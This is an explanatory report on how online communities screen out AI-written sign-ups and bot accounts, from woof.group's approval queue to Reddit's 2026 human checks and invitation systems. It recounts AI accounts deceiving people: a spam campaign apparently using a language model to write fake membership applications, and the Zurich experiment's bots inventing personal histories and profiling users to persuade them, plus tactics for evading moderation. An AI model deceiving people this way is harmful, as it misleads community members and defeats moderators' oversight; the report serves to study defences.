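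woof.group is a Mastodon server for about 600 queer leather enthusiasts. Its sign-up form asks for a sentence or two about the applicant's connection to queer leather, kink or BDSM, and what kind of play or gear they like. Kyle Kingsbury, who helps run the server, has moderated online communities since about 2004, according to Kingsbury's own *The future of comments is lies, I guess*.

Kingsbury gave three reasons for asking the question. Before the server had it, straight people with no interest in kink kept signing up, which was awkward for everyone. The question also selected for people who were willing to read and write, which helped when moderators needed to talk to them. And it kept out spammers so well that only a handful of spam accounts got in over almost six years.

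### An application in the right words

In mid-2025, someone or something calling itself "mrfr" sent woof.group a 52-word application. The applicant claimed to be a queer person with a long-standing interest in leather and kink who valued consent, safety and exploration, and listed power exchange, impact play, bondage and classic leather gear as particular interests.

Kingsbury thought this looked like a great application, with only two slightly odd features. Members usually describe themselves more specifically than "a queer person", for example as "a dyke" or "a non-binary bootblack", although younger people do use the vaguer phrase. The sentences also sounded a little like a language model's. Some applications from real people read the same way, so Kingsbury approved the account. A few hours later it advertised a report on graphene batteries, with a link to a company called Market Research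 Future.

Accounts named mrfr had also applied to other servers. At loud.computer, which had seven users, the applicant described itself as "a creative thinker" who enjoyed experimental art and unconventional digital spaces. At ni.hil.ist, it said it was drawn to irony and "a healthy dose of existential reflection". The ni.hil.ist moderators rejected the application. Other mrfr accounts claimed to belong to a car enthusiast and to a "bear" (gay slang for a large, hairy man) interested in interior design trends.

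In July 2025, Kingsbury strongly suspected that the company or a subcontractor was running an automated campaign in which a language model looked at each server, wrote a plausible application and then posted the spam (quoted in Willison, 2025). Kingsbury had phoned the company to ask about the posts but had not yet heard back.

The evidence for automation is indirect. Besides citing the style, Kingsbury argued that paying a person to research each server would have been expensive, and that a person would have noticed that these servers were poor targets because they had active moderators and few readers. The posts also contained mistakes that a human author would probably not make, such as treating a report on the interior design market as if it gave decorating tips. A badly paid worker with a chatbot could also have produced all of this, though automation seems more likely, and in either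 case moderators could no longer take a fluent application as evidence that the applicant belonged.

The words in the application had worked as shibboleths, though probably nobody had planned it. A language model can easily produce them because people have written about leather and kink in public for decades. The closest thing to a sign of machine writing was the phrase "a queer person", which was too common among real applicants to justify refusal. The three applications whose text Kingsbury published also did little more than repeat the server's own theme. A moderator could look for something that isn't on the server's front page, but this would count against shy people and beginners.

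Administrators discovered the campaign by comparing notes. It had several flaws that made this easy:

| What gave the accounts away | What an operator could do instead |
|---|---|
| They were all called mrfr | Use a different name for each account |
| They all linked to the same website | Spread the links over several websites |
| They connected from India, where woof.group has few users | Rent internet addresses in other countries |
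| They posted obvious spam within hours | Post ordinary messages first |

Kingsbury considered the problems with names, links and addresses trivial to fix. Building a believable persona would be harder but feasible. Kingsbury expected spam accounts to start mixing product recommendations with personal posts, and perhaps to reply to each other. The middle-school chat experiment, whose agents had a persona and a written memory, suggests that the basic technique is simple.

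A reader of Kingsbury's account suggested that moderators could learn to recognise the habits of AI writing. Kingsbury replied that dashes, parallel phrases and lists of three are normal in human writing, and that the campaign had fooled moderators who were already suspicious of AI text.

### How well people recognise AI text

The experiments most like an approval queue asked people to judge whether a person or an AI had written a self-introduction. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six such experiments, in which a total of 4,600 participants were right 50–52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. In a separate study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%, even though the text came from GPT-3, a model from 2020.

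Knowing the subject seems to help only a little. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study of 63 university lecturers who read excerpts from academic writing. They identified 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. Moderators who judged applications with the same accuracy would let in 43% of the bots and turn away 36% of the people. In another study in the review, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from advice written by experts.

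Experience of writing with AI can make a much larger difference. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles, judge whether AI had written each one, and explain their decisions. Five of the readers often used language models for their own writing. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article, which beat most of the automated detectors, and they did well even when the researchers had tried to disguise the AI text.

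We shouldn't expect the same from a moderator reading applications. The five readers had whole articles to judge and could combine their votes, while Kingsbury had 52 words. The readers relied heavily on particular words but also noticed more complex patterns, and a short application has less room for either. Yan and colleagues studied live chats, where messages were also short, and found no measurable advantage for people who knew more about AI.

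Moderators may also get worse as they work through a long queue. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people could not distinguish AI news text from human text, and their performance declined after about 30 items. The fatigue result is shaky because the paper reports 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, or about two each, but also a median of 12 items per person. Fatigue is still plausible, and a server under attack could receive 30 applications overnight.

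### Automated detectors

A moderator might paste an application into a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Most detectors calculate a score and label the text AI-written if the score passes a threshold. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that this can fail on short texts because the scores of human texts vary more when the texts are shorter, so more human texts can pass the threshold by chance.

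Suppose, for simplicity, that a text's score is the average of *n* independent token scores and that these averages follow a normal distribution. Their spread is then proportional to 1/√*n*. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of 200-token human texts lies 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. At 50 tokens, a little less than the length of mrfr's application, the spread doubles, so the same threshold lies 1.16 standard deviations above the average and wrongly flags about 12% of human texts. At 20 tokens, it wrongly flags about 23%.

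In practice, the average score can also shift with length, and *How Short Is Too Short?* points out that the detector may then flag fewer people but miss more AI text. The paper proposes a third verdict, "not enough text", for passages too short to judge. This is more honest than guessing, but a moderator who got that answer for most applications would still have to judge them without the detector's help.

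Detectors have also mistaken the work of people writing in a second language for AI text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a test of seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. After the researchers used AI to revise the essays, the average fell to 11.6%. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports the researchers' explanation that the detectors treated simple, predictable vocabulary as a sign of AI.

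That test used detectors from 2023, and newer ones can do much better on longer text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT as AI. But GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when its "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts were also counted. A moderator who rejects applicants over any hint of AI would therefore lose much of the benefit of a better detector.

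Published accuracy figures can also be too optimistic because a detector's threshold was chosen using the test texts. *READER* (2026) compares its own detector with 15 others, and gives each of the others the threshold that worked best on those texts. The paper acknowledges that this is impossible in practice because it requires knowing who wrote the texts. A study of 13 detectors, cited in *How Short Is Too Short?*, found false positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%.

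Even organisations that receive much longer texts can't be sure of their detection methods. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* reopened to submissions after saying it had an adequate way to tell human stories from AI ones. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, write that nobody knows how long or how well this will keep working.

### A worked approval queue

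Suppose a moderator does much better than the lecturers, catching 80% of bots and wrongly refusing 10% of people. The table shows what happens to 100 genuine applicants as the number of bots changes.

| Bots applying | Bots admitted | People refused | Bots as a share of new accounts | People as a share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 18% | 11% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 1% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 69% | 1% |

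When bots and people apply in equal numbers, most of the applicants the moderator refuses are bots, but nearly a fifth of new accounts are still bots. When bots are rare, the same moderator refuses ten people to stop four bots. Because the moderator refuses 80% of bots and 10% of people, refusals affect more people than bots whenever there is fewer than one bot for every eight people. A server with few bot applications may therefore do more harm than good by trying to guess which applicants are AI.

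The two mistakes also have different costs. Let *p* be the chance that an applicant is a bot, *A* the harm of admitting a bot, and *R* the harm of refusing a person. Refusal does less harm on average if

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *A*)

A link to a market research report annoys people until a moderator deletes it, but a person who is wrongly refused may lose their only connection to a niche community. If refusing a person does nine times as much harm as admitting a bot, a moderator should refuse only applicants who are more than 90% likely to be bots. Kingsbury had only a faint suspicion of mrfr, so approving the account was probably the right decision even though it turned out badly.

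*A* is much larger if the bot is a patient infiltrator that wants to collect members' private information or harass them, so it would make sense to refuse people on weaker evidence. But the moderator can't tell from the application which sort of bot might have written it.

### Asking for specifics

A moderator who is unsure can ask another question. In *fake AI-generated openmod forum applications*, Morrison (2025) describes doing this at a forum for energy modellers. Fake applications had increased, and they were harder to spot because genuine applicants also used ChatGPT to write equally bland text. Morrison wrote that "seeking specifics is our best defense".

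Two applicants gave the moderator nothing to check. One, asked for something specific and verifiable, praised the forum's "angel human guardians" and wished the moderator a nice weekend. The other said that energy modelling was useful to a geologist because it helped to predict how oil, gas and groundwater move through rock.

Better software could answer more convincingly, so Morrison's request is probably useful mainly because it gives moderators claims they can verify. A model can invent a research project more easily than a page on a university website or an account with five years of posts. When applicants to Hachyderm, another Mastodon server, mention an existing account, the moderators message that account and ask its owner to confirm the application, according to Hachyderm's *A Minute from the Moderators* (2025).

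This works less well for woof.group, because some applicants have not told anyone about their sexuality and would not want to link their application to a public identity. It also favours people with an online history.

Some moderators think that well-chosen questions are enough. A moderator of a server on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums similar to Reddit, wrote that the server received many AI applications and that they would still be easy to spot even if spotting them became ten times harder. That may be true of that server, but the moderator's impression would not account for any AI applications that everyone took for human.

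Live interviews would take this further. At 15 minutes each, interviewing all 200 applicants in the first row of the table would take 50 hours. Kingsbury thought software might pass such interviews within decades, and had already heard from colleagues about job applicants who used AI prompts and altered their video in real time. Text-chat interviews already look unreliable, since participants in Yan and colleagues' experiment rarely recognised an agent. Kingsbury also considered admitting only people who had met a moderator in person, which the section on invitations covers.

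### Watching new members

Probation lets a newcomer in, but limits what they can do or requires a moderator to check their posts until they have shown how they behave. It would probably have stopped mrfr, whose first post was about graphene batteries. It is also fairer to people whose applications sound like AI, since they get a chance to prove themselves.

Hachyderm's moderators have a related procedure for suspicious applications. They sometimes approve the account and immediately freeze or suspend it, because a rejection in Mastodon is final, while the owner of a suspended account can appeal. Mastodon also has no way to message someone whose application is pending. In July 2025 the moderators wrote that more and more accounts were arriving with automatically generated "plausible reasons to join". Some of these reasons were clearly AI text, though the moderators noted that a simple script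 could have produced similar ones.

A forum for the programming language Scala began reviewing newcomers' posts after a persistent spam attack. In *May be time to require pre-approval for new users*, an administrator explained that blocking posts with certain keywords had not been enough. The member who suggested the change had noticed that posts apparently remained visible while awaiting review. Members may also receive an email about each new post, so spam can reach them even if a moderator deletes it quickly.

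Operators can get around probation by waiting. A Lemmy user reported seeing accounts make a few harmless posts before they began to spam, although the accounts may have been hijacked. If moderators check the first five posts, an agent can cheaply write five dull ones. Some forums make newcomers take part in an introductory area for months before they can see everything else. This longer probation costs an agent little more, but many people would give up. The next section describes AI accounts that went unnoticed on Reddit long after they had joined.

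Probation makes bulk spam less profitable, because the operator has to keep each account going for longer before it earns anything. A membership fee does this more directly. CoSocial, a Canadian Mastodon server, charges $50 a year, far more than a link-spam account could be worth. A fee would also exclude people who can't afford it or don't want the payment on their bank statement.

### More applications than volunteers can read

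These measures only work if somebody has time for them, and attacks on Mastodon servers grew in 2026. Szell (2026), who helps run datasci.social, a server for data scientists, reported in August that attempted sign-ups had risen by more than 1,000% in a few weeks and attributed the increase to AI bots. The server added the rule "Only human users", though Szell admitted that it would not stop the bots.

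In September a wave of fake accounts hit many servers at once. Independent Federated Trust and Safety (IFTAS), a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, collected administrators' reports in *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026). One administrator first required approval for any username containing "bp" and rejected dozens by hand, then blocked registrations from software that identified itself as "aiohttp", which stopped 59 attempts in about eight hours. IFTAS warned that the attacker had changed methods several times in a few days and might be reading administrators' public posts. Some administrators shared their solutions only in private.

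IFTAS lists the wave on its home page as bulk account creation by generative AI agents, but the published reports don't show how much a language model was involved. "aiohttp" is a common tool for writing ordinary Python scripts, so at least part of the attack seems to have come from a program sending registrations straight to the server. A more careful operator would have disguised this. Moderators had to deal with the applications whether or not a language model was involved. If each takes a minute to read, 1,000 take almost 17 hours.

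Few server teams have that much time. IFTAS's *The 2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Report Is Here* (2026) gives an average of one moderator for every 3,500 users. In the same survey, 45% of administrators had at least three major jobs, such as maintaining the server, writing its policies and moderating posts, according to IFTAS's *The 2026 Social Web Operations Survey is Open* (2026).

The following year's survey covered more than 400 servers and found that automated spam and AI agents were moderators' main challenges. Hof (2026) writes in *Fediverse Report* that 58% of servers with more than ten accounts relied entirely on volunteers to moderate. Asked how running a community affected them, 27% of respondents said they had felt close to burnout in the past year, and another 14% said they had experienced it. Bot applications are only one cause, but longer interviews and probation would give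 the same people more work.

Software can do some of the sorting. The administrators of toot.wales, a Welsh server, have a fairly large moderation team but were not catching spam accounts as quickly as they wanted. At a conference session recorded in FediForum's *Stefan's Awesome Admin Tool for automated spam account management and other stuff* (2026), they described testing a program that looks for suspicious accounts. They needed it to be adjustable because Welsh usernames can contain long runs of what look like random consonants to an English speaker.

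Another service, Fediponics, scores each new sign-up and shares warnings between servers. Downes (2026), in *Fediponics*, thought it looked useful but noticed that the page for its source code, which the company advertised as open to inspection, seemed to have disappeared. In the survey described by Hof, 60% of respondents wanted shared services to handle bot and spam defence. A shared service could have detected immediately that mrfr was applying everywhere, whereas administrators discovered this through informal conversation. It would be less likely to take into account that woof.group's members seldom call themselves "a queer person".

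## Reddit's undetected AI accounts and its 2026 human check

An AI account that gets past an approval queue still has to take part without members noticing what it is. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried this from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The moderators ban bots and undisclosed AI text, and the researchers did not tell the moderators about the experiment until it was over.

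*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unsigned draft paper, describes how their accounts produced a reply:

1. A language model checked that the post could be answered without knowing about events after 2023.
2. Software assigned the post at random to one of three kinds of reply.
3. For personalised replies, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
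4. Language models wrote 16 possible replies.
5. Another model compared the replies in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and picked a winner.
6. An account posted the winner after a random delay of between ten minutes and three hours.

A researcher also read every comment to make sure it was not harmful. For the third kind of reply, the researchers trained a model on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten norms.

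| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% |
| AI, generic | 17% |
| AI trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% |
| Human members | 3% |

The AI figures cover 478 posts. The accounts had commented on 1,061, but the researchers left out any that were no longer there.

The model trained to sound like a member did worse than the others. The comparison is rough because the other replies came from a mix of three models, but it suggests that an AI account can do well on a debate forum without mastering the language that marks someone as a member.

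The accounts also invented personal histories. *META*, the moderators' announcement to the forum (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One comment about sexual abuse gave the ages of both people involved and said the abuse had happened more than two decades earlier. Moderators who ask applicants for specifics look for this sort of detail, but readers could not check it.

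The moderators filed an ethics complaint, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had given the researchers nonbinding advice to follow the platform's rules. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish.

### What the members noticed

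According to the draft, users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, though some read them closely enough to change their minds. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, which users award to comments that change their view. The accounts also earned more than 10,000 karma, Reddit's reputation score, which is based on other users' votes. Some Reddit forums require a minimum amount of karma to post, and these accounts might have met a modest requirement.

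The lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forum's rules may have discouraged members from voicing suspicions. When the moderators announced the experiment, they told members that discussing the fake accounts in that thread would not break Rule 3, which suggests that publicly accusing a member of being a bot normally could.

The human review also makes the result less informative about agents working alone. The reviewer was there to stop harmful comments but could also have removed a reply that was obviously machine-written. However, the models dated from 2024, and an operator could now use much better ones.

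The persuasion figures also have problems. Willison pointed out that the researchers' instructions allowed the models to make up experiences, so the study may only show that people who invent stories win more arguments than people who don't. Alpert and Adams (2025) add in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* that the study did not control for other bots, so some of the AI accounts may have been persuading other AI accounts. These objections weaken the comparison with human members more than the finding that nobody complained. If anything, the made-up stories make that finding more worrying, since an operator with bad intentions would use them too.

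### What Reddit's filters noticed

Reddit's software was better than its users at detecting the AI accounts. Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers disclosed (62%). *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a 404 Media article, reports that automated spam filters had shadowbanned these 21 accounts. A shadowban hides an account's posts from everyone else without notifying its owner.

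Reddit appears to have removed some of the fake accounts before the moderators complained, because the moderators wrote that the researchers had already told them which ones were removed. Alpert and Adams ask why Reddit waited for the complaint, but they also describe some confusion about the order of events. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had detected many of the accounts but did not know about the experiment while it was running. The filters seem to have treated the accounts as ordinary spam.

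It isn't clear what gave them away. A platform can look at account signals, such as how fast an account posts or whether it shares an internet address with other accounts. The researchers had disguised their posting speed by delaying replies. But they were a small team running dozens of accounts on the same forum, which may have left a pattern that wasn't visible in any single comment.

This fits what happened on Mastodon, where administrators caught mrfr through its repeated name and links after its application had fooled a moderator. An operator can use a language model to improve a comment's text with almost no effort, but improving the signals takes more work because it requires separate devices, connections and account histories.

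The comparison between readers and filters has limits. The 34 accounts were not independent, so if the filters detected something that several of them shared, that one discovery could have led to many removals. We also don't know how many real people the same filters shadowbanned during those months, and a filter that removes 62% of AI accounts is only useful if it removes very few real people.

Thirteen of the 34 accounts survived, and someone who expects to lose accounts can start with more. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that new Reddit accounts were on sale in November for 9.3 cents and accounts registered in 2022 for 55.5 cents. At that survival rate, each surviving account would cost about 24 cents new or $1.45 old. A company that wants to praise its own product in a forum could easily afford this, though it would be expensive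 for someone posting junk links.

Only the platform can use most of these signals. The volunteers who moderate r/changemyview can read comments and look through an account's public history, but they can't see its IP address. The operator of an independent forum with its own server can see IP addresses, but only those of the forum's visitors, and so has far fewer accounts to compare than Reddit does.

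### Digg had signals too

Digg's failed relaunch shows the risk of relying too much on account signals. Its public beta opened in January 2026 and lasted two months. Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) quotes the closing message from the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, who wrote that spammers had arrived within hours. They had noticed that Google still ranked links from Digg highly, which made the site valuable to them before it had much of a community. The company used detection tools and mass bans, but Mezzell wrote that "none of it was enough".

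Digg had at least two disadvantages compared with Reddit. Nearly all its accounts were new, so it probably couldn't learn much from their age or history. It also relied on votes to rank links, and a fake vote contains no text for a moderator or an AI-text detector to judge.

Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, returned to the company full-time in April. In May, he previewed a new version that gathers news about AI, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. *Digg tries again, this time as an AI news aggregator* (2026) describes it as looking nothing like a Reddit clone. So Digg did not find a way to keep bots out of its planned community, and built something else.

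### Reddit's measures of March 2026

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had promised a response to human-like bots soon after the Zurich experiment. In May 2025 Huffman wrote that the company would need to know whether users were human, but never their names, as *Reddit will tighten verification to keep out human-like AI bots* reports. The details came on 25 March 2026, less than two weeks after Digg's announcement. In a post titled *Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)*, Reddit (2026) announced four measures:

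- Permitted bots would carry an "App" label.
- Reddit would keep removing spam and harmful bots.
- Accounts that behaved suspiciously might have to confirm that a person was behind them, and Reddit might restrict those that couldn't.
- Users would get easier ways to report suspected bots.

The labels appeared on account profiles from 31 March. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two, one for programs built with Reddit's own developer tools and one for other automated accounts. Reddit encouraged developers to register their bots and to keep a separate account for personal use. The labels help users recognise openly run bots, but someone running a secret campaign won't register. The labels could also make unlabelled bots more convincing, because Huffman told users in his post to assume that any account without a label is human.

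Huffman stressed that the human check would be rare and not a sitewide requirement. Reddit chooses which accounts to check using signals that include how quickly an account writes or posts, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). The check gives the owners of flagged accounts a chance to clear themselves, which is fairer than a shadowban that a real person might not notice for weeks.

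Reddit named three ways to pass the check. The first is a passkey, a login key that a person unlocks on their device with a touch, a face scan or a PIN. The second is an outside biometric service such as World ID, which is meant to show that someone is a distinct person without revealing their name. The third is a government ID, which Reddit called the least secure and least private option and uses only where the law requires it. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reported that Reddit was starting with passkeys and Face ID and was still considering World ID.

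### What a passkey proves

A passkey uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. What one key signs, the other can verify, but nobody can practically work out the private key from the public one. A check works like this:

1. The user's device creates the two keys. It keeps the private key and gives the public key to Reddit.
2. Reddit sends the device a random number that it has not used before.
3. The device asks the user for a touch, a look or a PIN.
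4. Once unlocked, the device uses the private key to sign the random number, and sends back the signature.
5. Reddit uses the public key to verify the signature.

The device signs the random number *r* by computing *σ* = Sign(private key, *r*) and sends *σ* to Reddit, which accepts it if Verify(public key, *r*, *σ*) is true. Because *r* is new each time, nobody can pass by resending an old signature.

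A valid signature proves that something holding the private key responded just now. If that was an ordinary phone, somebody probably unlocked it. But Reddit receives only the device's report that it was unlocked, not the fingerprint or face scan, so the evidence is only as reliable as the device.

An operator could write software that creates its own passkeys and approves every request without a person. One Slashdot commenter compared passkeys to the key pairs programmers use to log in to servers, and noted that they weren't designed to prove a human was present. Reddit could accept only devices with a certificate from an approved manufacturer, but the same commenter expected this to be difficult. This restriction would also exclude people who keep their passkeys in other software.

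Even with a genuine phone, a passkey leaves most of the claims about an account unproved:

| Claim | What a passkey check adds |
|---|---|
| Presence | Somebody probably unlocked a device at the time of the check |
| Membership | Nothing |
| Uniqueness | Nothing, since one person can make passkeys for many accounts |
| Continuity | Nothing after the check, unless Reddit repeats it |
| A person wrote the posts | Nothing |

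The lack of uniqueness comes partly from good privacy design. A device makes a new pair of keys for each account so that websites can't use the keys to link a person's accounts. This protects someone who keeps separate accounts for work and for discussing an illness, but also someone who runs 50 accounts for advertising. Reddit might still connect those 50 accounts through other signals.

A relay would therefore be cheap. If a worker needed 30 seconds to open an account and unlock a phone, each check would cost less than two cents at the wage assumed earlier for CAPTCHA workers, and the worker would not have to solve anything.

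Huffman acknowledged most of this. He conceded in the post that a passkey proves only that "a human probably did something", and called it a starting point. That is a reasonable description. A passkey check would still stop operators who haven't prepared for it, and preparing would mean paying somebody or writing new software. The check takes most real users a few seconds.

### A human check and a rule about AI text

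Huffman said in an interview quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood* that Reddit's check is meant to establish whether a human is using Reddit at that moment, "regardless of the tooling you're using". It is not meant to find out who wrote a post. Reddit allows people to post AI-written text and lets individual communities ban it.

Reddit has good reasons not to ban AI text sitewide. Many people use AI to correct their grammar or translate their posts, and a ban would require Reddit to judge text, which people and software both do badly when the text is short. But the policy gives a community like r/changemyview little help in enforcing its rule on undisclosed AI text, because Reddit's check only tests whether a person is present. A member could pass the check and then paste in a chatbot's arguments, and the moderators would still have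 only the text to judge by.

Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed the new check because each had a researcher behind it. They probably would have, if a researcher had been willing to unlock a phone for each one. Reddit had removed 21 of the accounts, however, so Novaknown is wrong to say that nobody caught them. Passing the check also wouldn't have made the experiment acceptable to Reddit, since Lee said that it broke the site's user agreement.

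The 13 accounts that survived point to a different weakness. Reddit checks only accounts that it already suspects, so it would probably not have asked those 13 to do anything. If Reddit flags a share *f* of AI accounts, and a share *g* of those fail the check, the share it stops is

*f* × *g*

Even a perfect check, with *g* equal to 1, stops only the accounts that Reddit has flagged.

Checking everybody would remove that limit, but more people would fail to complete the check. *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years* (Rijo, 2026) gives figures for the second quarter of 2026 that imply about 52.6 million logged-in visitors a day. Suppose 5% of people can't or won't complete a check, 80% of AI accounts fail it, and Reddit flags 1% of people and 62% of AI accounts, as in the Zurich case.

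| Policy | AI accounts stopped | People shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Check only flagged accounts | 50% | About 26,000 |
| Check everyone | 80% | About 2.6 million |

These figures are invented, except for the visitor numbers and the 62%, but they illustrate why a large platform might prefer to check selectively and how a "rare" mistake can affect thousands of people.

### Removals, reports and objections

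Reddit said in its post that it removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone sees what they posted. That would be more than 36 million a year. The number of removals reflects how many accounts operators try to create, but it doesn't measure how well the defences work. We can't calculate a false acceptance rate without knowing how many bots Reddit missed. An operator who replaces every removed account can also raise the number of removals without doing any less damage.

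Figures about what users see are more useful. CX Today (2026) reports that in the second quarter Reddit blocked 23 million views of spam a day and users' exposure to spam fell by 20%, apparently compared with the first quarter, which is a real but modest improvement. Reddit can measure only the spam it eventually recognises. If it never identified accounts like the 13 survivors, it would count their comments as normal conversation.

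Some of the remaining spam comes from companies with a new reason to post, which is to influence chatbots' product recommendations. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes brands that secretly promote themselves on Reddit because chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini draw on its posts. A successful comment can therefore influence people who never visit Reddit. According to Novaknown, one seller charges 20 cents for a comment from an older account and two cents per upvote.

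Bloomberg also notes that Reddit relies heavily on its users to remove posts that break the rules. Huffman called them "increasingly great Turing testers" and wanted to treat hostile replies, such as one telling a bot to go away, as reports. The Zurich experiment gives little support for his confidence. A Slashdot commenter had noticed people on Reddit calling a comment AI just because they disliked it. If Reddit counts those accusations as evidence, unpopular members will face more checks. The harm should be small if Reddit only asks them to unlock a phone, but it would be larger if an accusation led directly to a ban.

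Other Slashdot commenters worried about where the checks would lead. Several expected Reddit to extend them to everyone and eventually ask for ID. One user, who had been locked out of a car rental account by its CAPTCHA, feared false positives. Another pointed out that people leaving Reddit might look like bots if they deleted years of posts, whether they did it one at a time or with a program. Slashdot's readers are not typical of Reddit's users, and Reddit has said that it doesn't want anyone's identity. But age-verification laws already require ID in some places, so the fear of wider checks is plausible.

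### Moving behind a login

In July 2026, Reddit also began requiring a login to read the site in its old design. Cole K (2026), in *So Reddit has decided that plain HTML is unsafe*, quotes the company's explanation that logged-out use of this version was "a significant source of abusive scraping and automated traffic". Cole K objects that the new design was still open to logged-out visitors.

On 29 October, Huffman announced that Reddit as a whole would become "a primarily logged-in experience". In the second quarter, 77.7 million of its 130.3 million daily visitors were logged out. Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, reports that tests would begin outside the United States before the end of the year. Logged-out visitors would still be able to see the homepage and any post they reached from a search engine. Reddit's reasons included better-targeted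 advertising and protection from scraping. It would not ask for real names.

A login requirement doesn't check whether a user is human, because an AI agent with an account can meet it as well as a person can. Commenting and voting on Reddit already required an account, so the requirement would not have affected the Zurich accounts. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) cites Huffman's explanation that Reddit needs to know only that a user is logged in.

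Putting a community's old threads behind a login could make some knowledge checks slightly harder to pass, because an agent without an account couldn't look up answers in them as easily. But an operator can buy an account for less than ten cents and read the threads that way. Some agents may not need to log in, because Reddit licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI.

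## Invitations, vouching and meeting in person

The operator of an AI agent can buy an old Reddit account for less than a dollar without knowing anyone on the site, but some communities require an existing member to vouch for a newcomer. They may also hold that member responsible for the newcomer's conduct. An agent can look up the answer to a knowledge check, but vouching depends on a relationship, which the operator has to form, fake or buy.

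### Invitation trees

Lobsters is a link-sharing site about computing. New users need an invitation from a member to open an account, and the site publishes a tree showing who invited whom. MentionMe's *Lobste.rs* calls this a "light accountability chain", in which inviters are not responsible for everything their invitees do.

The invitation tree is most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose a moderator catches an account posting machine-written advertisements. On an open forum, the operator's other accounts may have no visible connection to it. With a tree, the moderator can check who invited the account and whom else that member invited, and can remove the whole branch if it looks bad. A contributor to *A system allowing existing user to vouch for new invitees*, a discussion about Mastodon and similar networks, describes making the same checks when somebody causes trouble. Mastodon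 shows administrators who invited an account, so they can run these checks without publishing members' connections.

An invitation is mainly evidence of membership, because someone inside the community thinks the newcomer belongs there. It doesn't establish uniqueness, since members can invite their own second accounts. If the inviter is wrong, other members see the spam and moderators clean it up, while the inviter may lose only some reputation. Inviters also can't easily tell how well they have chosen. A feature request for Lobsters, Good First Issue's *Comments of people you've invited* (2026), proposes a page showing members what their invitees have posted.

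The invitation requirement stops some agents. *Why I observe lobste.rs instead of posting*, a blog post in the voice of an autonomous agent, explains that the agent had no one to invite it and chose not to pester strangers for an invitation. An operator could easily instruct an agent to pester strangers.

An invitation also doesn't guarantee that members write their own later posts. *Banned on Lobsters* describes how its author lost the right to submit links to their own blog after a moderator decided that a language model had written one of the blog's articles, which the author denies. Lobsters therefore still has to make the same uncertain judgements about who wrote a text as a site without invitations.

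The creator of Lobsters, stein (2023), was proud of its invitation tree but wrote that the site hadn't grown into what he had hoped. Requiring invitations makes it harder for a site to grow, though that may not be why Lobsters fell short of his hopes.

### Vouching for programmers

Open-source software projects let strangers propose changes to their code. Writing a proposal used to take enough effort to discourage most people with nothing useful to offer, but AI has made it easy to produce changes that look plausible and are worthless. In February 2026, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto introduced Vouch, a tool that lets projects restrict contributions to people somebody has vouched for.

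Willison (2026) explains in *Vouch* that a project's contributors can vouch for a user by commenting on GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code. They can also "denounce" a user to block them. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch*, each project sets its own standards and can choose which activities require a vouch.

A vouch is evidence that somebody in the project trusts the account to contribute, which is a version of the membership claim. It is weaker evidence that the account belongs to a human, because an agent that had submitted good code might earn a vouch too. A mistaken vouch mostly harms the maintainers who review the code, and Hashimoto's basic design doesn't automatically penalise the person who vouched.

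Projects can also use each other's lists, as It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* reports. This saves a trusted programmer from starting again at every project, but it can spread mistakes. Suppose each of 50 projects has an independent 1% chance of wrongly vouching for a particular account, and one vouch is enough to get it into all of them. The account then has about a 40% chance of getting in.

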